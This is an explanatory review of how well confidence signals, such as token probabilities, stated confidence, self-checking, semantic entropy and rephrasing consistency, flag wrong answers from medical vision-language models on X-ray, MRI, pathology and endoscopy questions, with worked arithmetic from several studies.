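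Token probabilities are also hard to interpret in reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Their first token therefore doesn't indicate the answer. By the time they reach an answer such as "No", the reasoning has usually determined it, so that token can have a probability near 1 even if the reasoning was full of doubt.

### The probability of a longer answer

A free-text answer has many tokens, and their probabilities have to be combined into one score. Multiplying them gives the probability of the whole answer, but this penalizes long answers. Researchers therefore often take the negative logarithm of each token's probability, which is higher for more surprising tokens, and use the mean or the maximum. *HD-NDEs* (2025) gives both versions of this negative log-likelihood (NLL):

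$$\text{Mean NLL}=-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\log p_t,\qquad \text{Maximum NLL}=\max_t\,(-\log p_t)$$

Here *p*ₜ is the probability of the token the model wrote at step *t*, and *L* is the number of tokens.

Suppose a model is asked which lung has collapsed and assigns a probability of 0.5 each to left and right. If it answers only "Left", the mean NLL is 0.69. If it instead writes a ten-token sentence in which "left" has a probability of 0.5 and each of the other nine tokens has 0.98, those nine tokens bring the mean NLL down to 0.09, which corresponds to an average probability of about 0.92 per token, even though the model is just as uncertain about the lung.

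Fluent wording raises the likelihood of an answer. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) found this effect in text-only reasoning, where punctuation, mathematical symbols and digits had higher average certainty than ordinary words in every model tested. Later pieces of a word also tend to be more certain than the first, because few endings are plausible once a model has written "pneumo". A long medical term can therefore raise an answer's score even if the term is wrong.

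The maximum NLL avoids this dilution and is 0.69 for both answers in the example. But the most surprising token may have nothing to do with the diagnosis. If the model writes "small" with a probability of 0.3 because "tiny" and "slight" would do equally well, the maximum rises to 1.20. *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) distinguishes uncertainty about the fact, about which words to use, and about which claim to make next. A plain token score mixes all three, although only the first bears directly on whether the answer is true.

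Token entropy uses the probabilities of the tokens the model could have written as well as the one it did:

$$H_t=-\sum_{w}p_t(w)\log p_t(w)$$

The sum runs over every token *w* in the vocabulary, and researchers again take the mean or maximum over the answer. If "left" has a probability of 0.5 and "right" has the other 0.5, the entropy is 0.69. If the other 0.5 is instead spread evenly over 50 tokens, the entropy is 2.65, although the NLL of "left" is the same in both cases. Entropy therefore distinguishes a choice between two answers from a wider spread, but it doesn't show whether the 50 tokens are different diagnoses or different ways of wording one.

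*When are likely answers right?* (2026) found that, for one model on one dataset, more probable answers were often more likely to be correct. Among several answers to the same question, however, the more probable one was not consistently better. A hospital could use an answer's probability to decide which questions to review, but should be wary of using it to choose between two diagnoses for one patient.

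Token probabilities are even harder to use for full reports. *RadFlag* (2024) flagged the chest X-ray reports with the highest mean NLL or mean entropy, and found that false statements were about as common in the reports it accepted as in those it flagged. One possible reason is that the mean hides variation between tokens. Asadi, Nedaee and colleagues (2026) observed in *Deterministic Hallucination Detection in Medical VQA via Confidence-Evidence Bayesian Gain* that confidence tends to be uneven from token to token in answers that contradict the image.

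### Asking the model

P(True) is the probability a model assigns to its own answer being correct. In *Separating Capability from Confidence* (2026), the model receives the image again along with its answer and generates one token. The score is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". The answer's wording affects this score less than it affects NLL, because the score applies to the answer as a whole. A hospital without access to token probabilities can repeat the check and count the replies, as *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) does. Seven "true" replies out of ten give a score of 0.7.

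Stated confidence requires only the model's text. The prompt usually asks for a number from 0 to 100 alongside the answer. Byun and colleagues tested a variant that asks for the three best answers with a probability for each, and uses the highest probability.

| Signal | What it measures | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the chosen option | Preference for one option over the others | Probabilities of the option tokens |
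| Mean or maximum NLL | How predictable the wording was | Probability of each token in the answer |
| Mean or maximum token entropy | How widely probability was spread at each step | Probabilities of all tokens, or the top few as an approximation |
| P(True) | The model's judgment of its finished answer | A second query with token probabilities, or many repeated queries |
| Stated confidence | The number the model writes when asked | Text only |

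*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) used text-only questions to test whether a stated "90%" is the model's estimate of its chance of being right. Each model answered a question and rated its confidence. Later it saw its answer again and had to either give it to a fictitious user or reply "I don't know".

In four models that do not write out their reasoning, confidence stated on a labelled scale predicted this choice better than it predicted correctness, with a difference in AUROC of 0.05 to 0.26. For the probability of the chosen option, the same difference ranged from −0.06 to 0.14 and was usually near zero.

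A model that withheld its low-confidence answers could produce such a gap, even if its confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted the choice, but its ability to predict correctness fell almost to chance. Stated confidence seems to partly measure how ready the model is to stand by an answer.

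### How well these signals rank answers

Khanmohammadi and colleagues compared four of these signals on medical images, pooling answers from five open-weight VLMs. In their self-rating method, the model scores its answer from 0 to 100 in a separate query. The table lists the AUROC of each signal.

| Signal | SLAKE | GMAI-MMBench | PathVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean log-likelihood | 0.659 | 0.626 | 0.651 |
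| Mean token entropy | 0.658 | 0.625 | 0.653 |
| P(True) | 0.646 | 0.617 | 0.561 |
| Self-rating | 0.632 | 0.557 | 0.573 |

The two token scores perform best throughout, though only barely on SLAKE, and none of the four signals performs well. The pooled figures may even overstate their performance, because the models' accuracies ranged from 31% to 72% and a signal could score better simply by being higher for the more accurate models. P(True) and self-rating also greatly overstated the chance that an answer was correct, with calibration errors of 24% to 47%.

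Token probabilities did much better on text-only exam questions. Bentegeac and colleagues gave nine language models 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam. The AUROC of the chosen option's probability ranged from 0.70 to 0.87, compared with 0.51 to 0.70 for stated confidence. Entropy over the options did about as well as the chosen option's probability. Perplexity, which combines the probabilities of all the tokens in the answer, did worse, with an AUROC of 0.77 for Llama 3.1-70b, compared with 0.84 for the chosen option's probability. One possible reason is that the extra tokens mostly reflect wording.

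The exam results do not apply directly to images. Every exam answer was a single letter, while the VLMs in the image study often wrote free text. Those VLMs were also less accurate than most of the exam models, and both signals worked better in more accurate models.

Some evidence also favors stated confidence. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) notes that token probabilities become less reliable after a model is trained on human feedback, and earlier work found that carefully worded requests for a percentage can then give better-calibrated numbers. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) reports average calibration errors of only 0.06 to 0.127 for six commercial models on text-only medical questions. But those models were right 85% to 91% of the time, so stating 90% confidence in every answer would also have produced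 low calibration errors.

### A test on brain MRI

*Answer or Defer?* is the most direct test of whether stated confidence can be used to decide which answers skip review. It builds on *Confident but Unreliable* (Sabbaghziarani, Abavisani and Plis, 2026), which tested six VLMs on several kinds of questions about brain MRI. Average stated confidence on wrong answers ranged from 82% to 97%, and was highest for Gemma-4-12B, the most accurate model.

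The newer study adds two reasoning models and concentrates on one question, whether a slice (a single two-dimensional image from a scan) shows a tumor or gross abnormality. The researchers gave each of the eight open-weight models 3,888 slices: 1,206 from 150 patients treated for glioma, a type of brain tumor, and 2,682 from 100 healthy volunteers. They counted a patient slice as positive if annotators had outlined at least 25 square millimeters of abnormality on it, which was true of 840 of the 1,206 (70%). They treated every volunteer slice as negative.

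Each model chose between "yes" and "no", shown in random order, and stated a confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers tried every confidence threshold and recorded the largest share of slices for which a hospital could accept the model's answer without exceeding a given error rate. Because they chose each threshold after seeing which answers were right, the test favored the models.

On the patients' slices, no confidence threshold brought any model's error rate down to 5%, however few slices it accepted. At an error rate of 10%, Gemma-4-12B accepted 24.4% of slices and every other model accepted at most 2.5%. The table covers only the patients' slices, except for average confidence, which is a range over both groups. The last two columns give the share of slices accepted at an error rate of up to 20%, first with a confidence threshold and then by accepting every "yes" regardless of confidence.

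| Model | Sensitivity | Specificity | Average stated confidence | Threshold | Every "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 42.3% | 61.5% | 88–90% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 19.8% | 87.2% | 67–73% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4.2% | 98.4% | 67–70% | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 61.9% | 47.3% | 87–89% | 0% | 0% |
| MedGemma-4B | 42.4% | 81.4% | 95% | 0% | 35.2% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 61.6% | 70.2% | 92–94% | 48.3% | 51.9% |
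| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 63.7% | 57.3% | 80–81% | 2.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 69.0% | 60.1% | 95–96% | 57.8% | 0% |

Sensitivity is the share of positive slices answered "yes", and specificity is the share of negative slices answered "no". For Gemma-4-12B and MedGemma-4B, accepting every "yes" covered more slices than any threshold on confidence. The threshold's apparent success with Qwen3.6-27B is weak evidence that confidence is informative, because the model's "yes" answers exceeded the 20% error limit by only a quarter of a percentage point and the threshold had to lower the error rate only slightly. Gemma-4-12B's result at the 10% limit is better evidence that confidence carries some information, because about 17% of its "yes" answers were wrong and the threshold selected a sizeable group with fewer errors.

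Stated confidence was also only slightly lower for small lesions, which the models missed most often. Between the smallest and largest lesions, Qwen3.6-27B's sensitivity nearly doubled, while its average confidence rose from 95% to 96%.

Results from the healthy volunteers alone would have misled a hospital. InternVL2.5-8B answered "no" to 95.7% of their slices, so it met the 5% target without any review, but it missed more than half of the patients' positive slices.

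### Where the link between confidence and correctness comes from

The correlation between confidence and correctness had opposite signs in the two groups for all eight models. *Answer or Defer?* explains how this can happen by splitting the covariance between confidence and correctness into two parts. The covariance is positive when correct answers tend to have higher confidence.

Let *c* be the stated confidence, and let *z* be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Let *q* be the share of slices answered "yes". The average confidence is μ₁ for "yes" answers and μ₀ for "no" answers. PPV is the share of "yes" answers that are right, and NPV is the share of "no" answers that are right.

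The covariance is the average of *c* × *z* minus the average of *c* times the average of *z*. Among the "yes" answers alone, the average of *c* × *z* is therefore their own covariance plus μ₁ × PPV. Among the "no" answers, it is their covariance plus μ₀ × NPV. Weighting the two by how often each answer occurs gives the average over all slices:

$$\begin{aligned}E[cz]={}&q\,[\text{Cov}(c,z\mid\text{yes})+\mu_1\,\text{PPV}]\\&+(1-q)\,[\text{Cov}(c,z\mid\text{no})+\mu_0\,\text{NPV}]\end{aligned}$$

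The overall average confidence is *q*μ₁ + (1 − *q*)μ₀, and the overall accuracy is *q* PPV + (1 − *q*) NPV. Subtracting their product and collecting terms leaves:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{Cov}(c,z)={}&q(1-q)(\mu_1-\mu_0)(\text{PPV}-\text{NPV})\\&+q\,\text{Cov}(c,z\mid\text{yes})+(1-q)\,\text{Cov}(c,z\mid\text{no})\end{aligned}$$

The first line is the answer term, which is positive whenever the answer that gets higher confidence is also right more often, even if the model gives every "yes" the same confidence. The second line contains the within-answer terms, which are positive when right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones of the same kind. A hospital needs those terms to find the doubtful cases among the "yes" answers.

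Gemma-4-12B's average confidence was 96.9% on correct "yes" answers, 97.0% on wrong "yes" answers, and 90.5% on both correct and wrong "no" answers. Its confidence therefore depended mostly on which answer it gave. With these averages, the answer term is about +0.006 for the patients, because "yes" answers about them were right more often than "no" answers. For the volunteers, every "yes" is wrong and every "no" is right, so PPV − NPV is −1, the answer term is about −0.016, and the within-answer terms are zero.

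These figures are approximate because the averages pool both groups. Pooling also explains how the "yes" averages can be nearly identical even though some better "yes" answers among the patients could be picked out with a threshold. The researchers had these averages for only four models, and in one, InternVL2.5-8B, a small within-answer signal had the opposite effect to the answer term.

### How the mix of cases changes the error rate

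The patients and volunteers differed in more than disease. For example, only the patients' images had the skull removed. To isolate the effect of lesion prevalence, the researchers kept each model's sensitivity and specificity fixed at their values on the patients' slices and changed only the share of positive slices.

For Gemma-4-12B, with a sensitivity of 0.616 and a specificity of 0.702, the arithmetic for 1,000 slices is:

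| | 70% positive | 10% positive |
|---|---|---|
| Correct "yes" | 700 × 0.616 = 431 | 100 × 0.616 = 62 |
| Wrong "yes" | 300 × 0.298 = 89 | 900 × 0.298 = 268 |
| **"Yes" answers that are wrong** | **17%** | **81%** |
| Correct "no" | 300 × 0.702 = 211 | 900 × 0.702 = 632 |
| Wrong "no" | 700 × 0.384 = 269 | 100 × 0.384 = 38 |
| **"No" answers that are wrong** | **56%** | **6%** |

Both columns describe the same model. It states "yes" more confidently than "no", so if 10% of the slices were positive, its higher confidence numbers would mostly accompany wrong answers. A clinic that follows glioma patients and a clinic that scans people with headaches could therefore see opposite results from the same model. For the four models with the necessary averages, "yes" and "no" answers were equally reliable when about half of the slices were positive.

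The calculation treats all "yes" answers as one group and does not test a threshold set at one clinic and used at another. It also assumes that specificity stays the same, but Gemma-4-12B's specificity was 0.702 on the patients' negative slices and 0.525 on the volunteers'. So although case mix explains how the correlation can reverse, the calculation does not prove that case mix caused the whole difference between these two groups.

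### How far to trust the MRI result

The main weakness of *Answer or Defer?* is its labels, which come from segmentation masks. Annotators drew these outlines using several types of MRI together, whereas each model saw one slice of one type. An outlined feature may be invisible on that slice, so a reasonable "no" would count as an error. The outlines also include surgical cavities and changes caused by radiation, and a treated brain may look abnormal where nobody drew an outline. No expert read the volunteers' slices.

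This problem could affect the 5% result most. If more than 5% of the labels on the accepted slices were wrong, a model that read every image correctly would still fail. The researchers therefore repeated the test for four models on slices with large lesions and on negative slices far from any outline, but still no threshold reached 5%. An error rate of 5% across all of a model's "yes" answers would have required a specificity of 0.91 to 0.94, and the models' specificities were 0.57 to 0.81. Mislabelling would have to be very common to explain that gap, though only a radiologist's reading of the same slices could rule this out.

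Coverage is less stable at the looser error targets. GLM-4.6V-Flash's coverage at 20% error rose from 2.5% to 56% on the easier slices, where the error rate of its "yes" answers was just above 20%, so a threshold had to exclude only a small share of them. The study reports no margins of error for coverage, and its thresholds might do worse on new patients. It also tests only single slices and one question, and the models may have seen these public images in training.

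### The same effect in token probabilities

The decomposition applies to any confidence score, and Sinhal and colleagues found a similar problem in token probabilities. They asked MedGemma-27B and Gemma-3-27B, the general model MedGemma was built from, to identify the tissue in small images of bowel samples. Neither was accurate enough to use. On the first collection of images, MedGemma got 40.6% right and Gemma-3 got 35.5%.

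MedGemma stated the same confidence for 96% of the images, so the number could not be used to rank them. Its AUROC was 0.499 on the first collection and 0.528 on a second one from different patients. Gemma-3 stated nine different confidence values, and its AUROC was about 0.70 on both collections. MedGemma, the medical version, was more accurate, but its stated confidence was less useful. The researchers could not confirm exactly which versions the server was running, so the difference may not be due to medical training alone.

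MedGemma's token probabilities varied much more, but on the second collection they ranked the images worse than chance. Among images given the same label, they separated correct from incorrect answers well, with an AUROC of 0.904 for background and 0.880 for fat. But MedGemma labelled 57.5% of the images smooth muscle, with an average probability of 94.2%, and was right on only 13.0% of them. Its background and fat answers had lower probabilities, 80.5% and 84.0%, and were right 88% of the time. Ranking all the images together by probability therefore put most of the errors at the top.

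This reversal is less certain than it looks, because the 2,000 images came from only 25 slides. If images from the same slide are even modestly similar, the reversal could be due to chance.

As with the MRI scans, a simple rule that ignored confidence did better. Sinhal and colleagues ranked each answer in the second collection by how often MedGemma had been right when it named that tissue in the first. Averaged over all levels of coverage, the accepted answers were 57.7% accurate under this rule and 38.9% accurate when ranked by stated confidence.

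The prompt also affects how informative the stated confidence is. With a restructured prompt that gave step-by-step instructions, MedGemma's stated confidence reached an AUROC of 0.612 and 0.645 on the two collections, but the model's accuracy fell to about 27%. The researchers had chosen the original prompt for its accuracy across tissue types, without looking at confidence. A hospital that chooses a prompt this way could end up with a confidence score that is the same for every answer.

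### Asking a model to check its own answer

Checking an answer is often easier than finding one. For example, substituting a solution back into an equation shows whether it is correct. Jin and colleagues argue that questions about images rarely allow such an easy check, because a model that misread an X-ray has to read it again to notice the mistake.

The six models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers, and about half of their verdicts overall were wrong. Each model also judged the other models' wrong answers without being told where they came from. After adjusting for each model's leniency and how convincing its errors were, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the model had produced it itself.

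One possible explanation is that the models agree with whatever answer they are shown. Jin and colleagues hid the answer and had the model solve the question again, but in 79.0% of the cases where the first answer was wrong, the new answer repeated the error or was compatible with it. Another is that the models ignore the image when checking an answer. When they swapped in a similar image, 66.4% of the wrong answers accepted earlier were still accepted, as were 70.4% of the right ones. The image affected some verdicts but did little to help the models tell right answers from wrong ones.

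Using the verdicts as feedback lowered average accuracy from 41.2% to 38.6% over five rounds of checking and revising. Depending on the dataset, 67% to 96% of the initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end but had been approved, and at most 5.9% were corrected.

Jin and colleagues got better results by giving the model something narrower to check. Their method, MirageCheck, has the model answer again without seeing its first answer, then turns the disagreement between the two answers into a neutral question about the image. The model answers this question without seeing either earlier answer. It then decides which of the two its observation supports, and withdraws its approval of the original answer if the observation does not support it.

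Across the six models and five datasets, MirageCheck accepted 39.5% of wrong answers, compared with 58.9% for the best competing method, which has the model describe the image before it is given the answer. Part of the improvement came from rejecting more answers, both right and wrong. The reported averages imply that MirageCheck rejected about 38% of correct answers, against 26% for the competing method. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, and guessing would score 50%. MirageCheck scored 61.2%, only 3.4 percentage points higher than the competing method's 57.8%. In the five-round test, MirageCheck stopped accuracy from falling but did not raise it.

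## Agreement among repeated or rephrased answers

As one step, MirageCheck has a model answer a question again without access to its first answer. A simpler check uses only this step and treats a changed answer as a warning. This internal-consistency signal requires only the model's text, so a hospital can use it with a commercial model that doesn't provide token probabilities. The methods differ in what changes between one answer and the next.

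| Method | What changes | Score | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | Only chance | Share of samples that give the most common answer | Often 10 to 20 |
| Semantic entropy | Only chance | Spread of the samples over groups with the same meaning | Often 10 to 20, plus comparisons between them |
| Rephrasing | The wording of the question | Share of rewordings that change the answer | One per rewording, plus the original |
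| Component questions | A complex question becomes several simple ones | Whether the complex answer fits the simple ones | One per component, plus the complex answer |
| Zoomed view | The part of the image shown | Whether both views give the same answer | At least two |

### Sampling the same question several times

A model can draw each token at random according to its probabilities instead of always taking the most probable one. A setting called temperature controls how much the answers vary between runs. They hardly vary when it is near zero, and at 1 the model uses its probabilities unchanged. The simplest confidence score is the share of samples that give the most common answer. If seven of ten samples give the same answer, its confidence is 0.7.

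For a yes/no question answered with a single token, sampling at temperature 1 only estimates the token's probability, so it repeats any overconfidence in that probability. Qwen2.5-VL's average confidence on Kale and Bajwa's pneumothorax questions was 97.6%. At that probability, ten samples would all give the same answer 78% of the time. Sampling is more useful to a hospital when the answer is long, because many different sequences of tokens can lead to the same diagnosis and no single probability covers them all.

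### Grouping answers by meaning

Free-text answers seldom match word for word. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore measured uncertainty over meanings. Two answers go into the same group if each implies the other, which a language model usually decides. Semantic entropy then measures how evenly the samples spread over the groups:

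$$H=-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k$$

Here *p*ₖ is the share of samples in group *k*. Suppose a model gets an X-ray and the question "What is the main abnormality?" Of ten samples, seven say there is a pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), two say pneumonia and one says the X-ray is normal:

$$H=-(0.7\ln 0.7+0.2\ln 0.2+0.1\ln 0.1)=0.80\text{ nats}$$

A nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural. Entropy and the majority share both depend heavily on how answers are grouped. If four of the seven samples said "pleural effusion" and three said "fluid around the lung", counting them as different answers would raise the entropy to 1.28 nats and lower the majority share from 0.7 to 0.4, although the diagnosis is the same.

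Entropy also depends on how the minority answers divide. A 7–3 split has an entropy of 0.61 and a 7–1–1–1 split has 0.94, although the majority share is 0.7 in both. When only two answers are possible, entropy and majority share always rank questions in the same order.

If all ten sampled answers are "pleural effusion", they form one group with a share of 1, and the entropy is −1 × ln 1 = 0. The formula uses only the shares of the answers, so the entropy is 0 whether the X-ray shows an effusion and all ten answers are right, or it shows pneumonia without an effusion and all ten are wrong.

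Disagreement is more informative than agreement because it limits how often the model can be right on a question, whereas answers that all agree can all be wrong. If a question has one right answer and ten samples split 7–2–1, at most seven of them are right, and perhaps none are. This limit doesn't apply if several answers are valid, for example because the X-ray shows both an effusion and pneumonia.

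Farquhar and colleagues built the method to detect what they call confabulations, errors that are arbitrary and so tend to change from sample to sample. In an announcement from the University of Oxford (2024), Farquhar said the method would not catch mistakes a model makes consistently. Later variants weight answers by how similar they are, or compare answers about the original image with answers about an altered one.

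### Filtering radiology questions

*Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy* tested the method on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The researchers used the 500 questions of VQA-Med-2019 and 206 clinical images from their own hospital, for which the models had to give a diagnosis. Each model answered every question 15 times at temperature 1, then compared its answers in pairs to group them. The entropy is "discrete" because it is calculated from the number of answers in each group, without token probabilities. To measure accuracy, the researchers used a separate answer generated at temperature 0.1. A medical student graded these answers and passed doubtful cases to two radiologists.

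The table gives the results of the stricter of two thresholds, which accepted questions with an entropy of at most 0.3.

| Questions | Model | Accuracy, all questions | Share accepted | Accuracy, accepted questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-Med-2019 | GPT-4o | 59.0% | 61% | 79.0% |
| VQA-Med-2019 | GPT-4.1 | 63.2% | 75% | 76.1% |
| Hospital images | GPT-4o | 34.0% | 14% | 48.3% |
| Hospital images | GPT-4.1 | 34.5% | 61% | 45.2% |
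| Both | GPT-4o | 51.7% | 47% | 76.3% |
| Both | GPT-4.1 | 54.8% | 71% | 68.3% |

The paper prints 63.8% in the last cell, but its results for the two datasets and its reported gain of 13.5 points give 68.3%.

These are large gains, but most of the improvement on VQA-Med came from rejecting more questions of the harder types. GPT-4o answered only 13.6% of the 125 questions about abnormalities correctly, and the filter removed 114 of them. It removed only 11 of the 125 questions about the type of scan. If the filter had rejected the same number of questions of each type at random, GPT-4o's accuracy would still have risen from 59.0% to about 72.6%. The other 6.4 points came from separating right answers from wrong ones within each type. For GPT-4.1, this added less than two points.

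With GPT-4.1, refusing every question about abnormalities would work at least as well as the entropy filter and would need no repeated sampling. It would leave 375 questions with an accuracy of 80.0%, compared with 373 questions and 76.1% for the filter. The filter was more useful with GPT-4o, where the same rule would give an accuracy of 74.1%, although on 70 more questions. The study compares the filter only with answering every question, so it does not show whether entropy works better than a confidence score that needs less computation.

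Consistent answers can still be wrong. The filter accepted GPT-4.1's answers to 31 abnormality questions because they were consistent enough, but 28 were incorrect. Its accuracy on these questions was 9.7%, lower than its 12.8% on all abnormality questions.

The threshold is also loose for yes/no questions. The paper uses base-10 logarithms, so the 7–2–1 split has an entropy of 0.35 and fails, while a split of nine "yes" answers and six "no" answers has an entropy of 0.29 and passes. Among two-way splits of 15 answers, only eight to seven fails. A hospital that uses the method for yes/no questions would need a much lower threshold. It would also need a separate threshold for each model, because the same one rejected over half of the questions for GPT-4o and under a third for GPT-4.1.

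Each question cost about $0.72 with GPT-4o, of which $0.61 was for comparing the answers, and took about six seconds when the calls ran in parallel. According to Asadi and colleagues, semantic entropy usually requires 20 or more generated answers plus a separate model to compare them, while their own method requires three passes through the model.

### Errors that repeat in every sample

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested how well semantic entropy detects errors that a model repeats. They gave text-only models trivia and science questions, sampled 15 answers to each question a model got wrong, and separated the errors that recurred in all 15 samples from those that varied. Semantic entropy distinguished the varying errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, but its AUROC for the repeated errors was only 0.36 to 0.54.

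An error that recurs in every sample has an entropy of about zero, and no correct answer can score lower, so an agreement test will almost inevitably miss it. Across nine models with one to 72 billion parameters, the larger ones made far fewer errors that varied across samples but about as many that recurred. If medical VLMs follow the same pattern, agreement will catch a smaller share of the remaining errors as the models improve.

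Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, asked ten text models to produce something that met a criterion, such as an example of a medical concept, and later asked each model whether its result met the criterion. The models that agreed with themselves more often also reproduced more of the clinical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. This counts against choosing a model for its consistency, though it is a correlation across ten models. The test also compares producing with judging, so it provides little evidence about whether to trust agreement among repeated samples of one answer.

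### Checking a complex answer against simple ones

A model can repeat the same answer without being able to support it. *Measuring and Improving Complex-Atomic Answer Consistency in Endoscopic VQA* (Liu, Zhao and Yue, 2026) tests this on images from cameras inside the digestive tract. Its benchmark, EndoCA, pairs each complex question with simple questions about the same image. For example, a model that says an image contains visible text and a green or black box should also say "yes" when asked about each separately.

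The main set has 12,000 complex questions and 15,736 simple ones. Of the 11 models, a version of MedGemma-4B trained on endoscopy questions had the highest accuracy on the complex questions, 74.5%. But in 25.1% of the cases where it answered the complex question correctly, it got at least one simple question wrong. A similarly trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B was almost as accurate, at 72.1%, but its rate of such inconsistency was 42.4%. Claude Opus 4.7 had the lowest rate, 12.5%.

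Measuring inconsistency this way requires reference answers, which a hospital would not have for a new patient. Liu and colleagues therefore also tested a filter that uses only the model's own answers:

1. The model answers the complex question.
2. It answers each simple question separately.
3. It revises the complex answer in light of the simple ones.
4. It decides whether the revised answer fits them, and withholds it if not.

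On average, the four models still answered 75.9% of the questions, and accuracy rose from 63.3% on all questions to 71.0% on those they answered. Out of every 100 questions, they gave about 15 fewer wrong answers and nine fewer right ones. The share of answers withheld varied widely. The endoscopy version of MedGemma withheld 4.3% and gained 2.3 percentage points in accuracy, while Lingshu-7B withheld 41.1% and gained 12.3.

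The simple questions probably helped. In a control where the models revised and checked their answers without the simple questions, accuracy was 66.8% on the 84.5% of questions they answered. The comparison is not quite fair, because the full method also rejected more answers.

The question counts also imply that 69% of the "complex" questions have only one component. In one example, the complex question asks how many polyps are present in the tract shown, and its component asks how many polyps are in the image. For these questions, the method is closer to a test of rephrasing. For questions that combine several components, the dataset supplies the simple questions, but in a clinic a person or program would have to write them.

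### Comparing the whole image with a close-up

*EVADE* (Raiaan and Fahad, 2026), tested on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, changes the image but keeps the question the same. The model first answers from the whole image, with a confidence score that combines token probabilities and stated confidence. If the score is high enough, EVADE accepts the answer. Otherwise, the model marks the region it considers most relevant, and EVADE enlarges that region and asks the question again. If the two answers agree and at least one is confident enough, EVADE accepts the answer. If they disagree, the model answers a third time using both views, and EVADE withholds that answer unless its confidence is high enough.

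The expected calibration error (ECE) fell on all three test sets: from 0.241 to 0.184 on VQA-RAD, from 0.393 to 0.282 on SLAKE and from 0.317 to 0.173 on PathVQA. EVADE's filtering worked less well. Converting the reported accuracy and coverage into answers per 100 questions shows what it withheld.

| Test set | Right / wrong when answering everything | Right / wrong with EVADE | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
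| VQA-RAD | 74.1 / 25.9 | 69.7 / 27.1 | 3.2 |
| SLAKE | 70.7 / 29.3 | 56.8 / 28.1 | 15.1 |
| PathVQA | 63.9 / 36.1 | 48.6 / 21.9 | 29.5 |

On PathVQA, EVADE removed almost as many wrong answers as right ones, which raised accuracy on the answered questions from 63.9% to 68.9%. On SLAKE, it lost about 14 right answers for every wrong one it avoided. On VQA-RAD, it gave slightly more wrong answers than before, despite withholding some answers, because the extra steps can also replace a right answer with a wrong one.

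EVADE did improve the ranking of answers on SLAKE, where the model's original confidence ranked them worse than a random order would. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), where lower is better, was 0.327 with the original confidence, about 0.293 with a random order and 0.216 with EVADE. A plain confidence threshold kept 46.4% of the questions, with an accuracy of 59.6%. EVADE clearly improved on that threshold, but not on accepting every answer.

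The close-up itself seems to have contributed little. When Raiaan and Fahad replaced it with a second look at the whole image, the AURC on SLAKE was 0.215, and with a random crop it was 0.207. Yet the model was fairly good at finding the right region. On SLAKE, 25.7% of the regions it chose overlapped the annotated one by at least half (shared area divided by combined area), compared with 1.2% of random crops. The agreement test helped on two of the three datasets. Removing it raised the AURC to 0.237 on SLAKE and from 0.202 to 0.218 on VQA-RAD, but made no difference on PathVQA.

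### Rewording the question

Rewording a question tests whether the answer depends on the phrasing. In *Consistency and Uncertainty*, Khan and Fu used rewording to flag unreliable answers about everyday photographs. A small model received the image and a larger model's answer, then wrote new questions that should have the same answer. The score was the share of these questions to which the larger model gave its original answer.

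Answers that stayed the same across more rewordings were more often right. On a set of questions that require outside knowledge, the model BLIP could answer the 25% it was most confident about with an error rate of 20%. Among the questions whose answers stayed the same across all five rewordings, it could answer 44% at the same error rate. But only about 40% of the questions met that condition, so this was about 18% of the whole set, fewer than with confidence alone. The rewordings barely helped on questions that people had written to fool such models.

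The largest test on chest X-rays is *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026), which has 26,850 questions and 92,856 rewordings. GPT-4 wrote the rewordings, and GPT-5 mini kept only those that should have the same yes/no answer as the original for every possible X-ray. On the American X-rays, the flip rate (the share of rewordings that changed the answer) ranged from 3.3% for a fine-tuned MedGemma-4B to 36.8% for RadFM, an older medical model. Changing "Is there X?" to "Can X be identified?" or a similar phrase caused many more flips (25–35%) than using synonyms did (6–8%).

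A hospital could reduce the flips by converting every question to one template. On MedGemma-4B, this lowered the flip rate from 15.6% to 12.4%, but accuracy also fell, from 78.2% to 77.6%. The template also removed some of the disagreements that could have served as warnings.

### Consistency without the image

A model can easily give the same answer to every rewording of a question by ignoring the X-ray. Sadanandan and Behzadan checked for this in three models by replacing the X-ray with a blank image, and then with another patient's X-ray.

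| Model | Flip rate | Same answer with a blank image | Different answer with another patient's X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | 9.4% | 85.0% | 19.6% |
| MedGemma-4B | 18.2% | 66.4% | 30.8% |
| CheXagent | 28.1% | 71.2% | 26.4% |

MedGemma-27B had the lowest flip rate, which makes it look the most reliable, but its answers depended least on the image. A low flip rate doesn't always go with low dependence on the image, since CheXagent flipped most and still depended on the image less than MedGemma-4B did. The order of the two MedGemma models also reverses in the benchmark's main results, where MedGemma-27B flipped on 10.6% of rewordings and MedGemma-4B on 6.7%. The swap test can also understate how much a model depends on the image, because another patient's X-ray often has the same right answer. If a finding appears in 10% of X-rays, a perfect reader given two random ones would change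 its answer only 18% of the time.

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Consistent but Dangerous*, combined the two tests to classify individual answers:

| | Answer changes without the image | Answer stays the same without the image |
|---|---|---|
| **Same answer to every rewording** | Ideal | Dangerous |
| **Different answer to some rewording** | Fragile | Worst |

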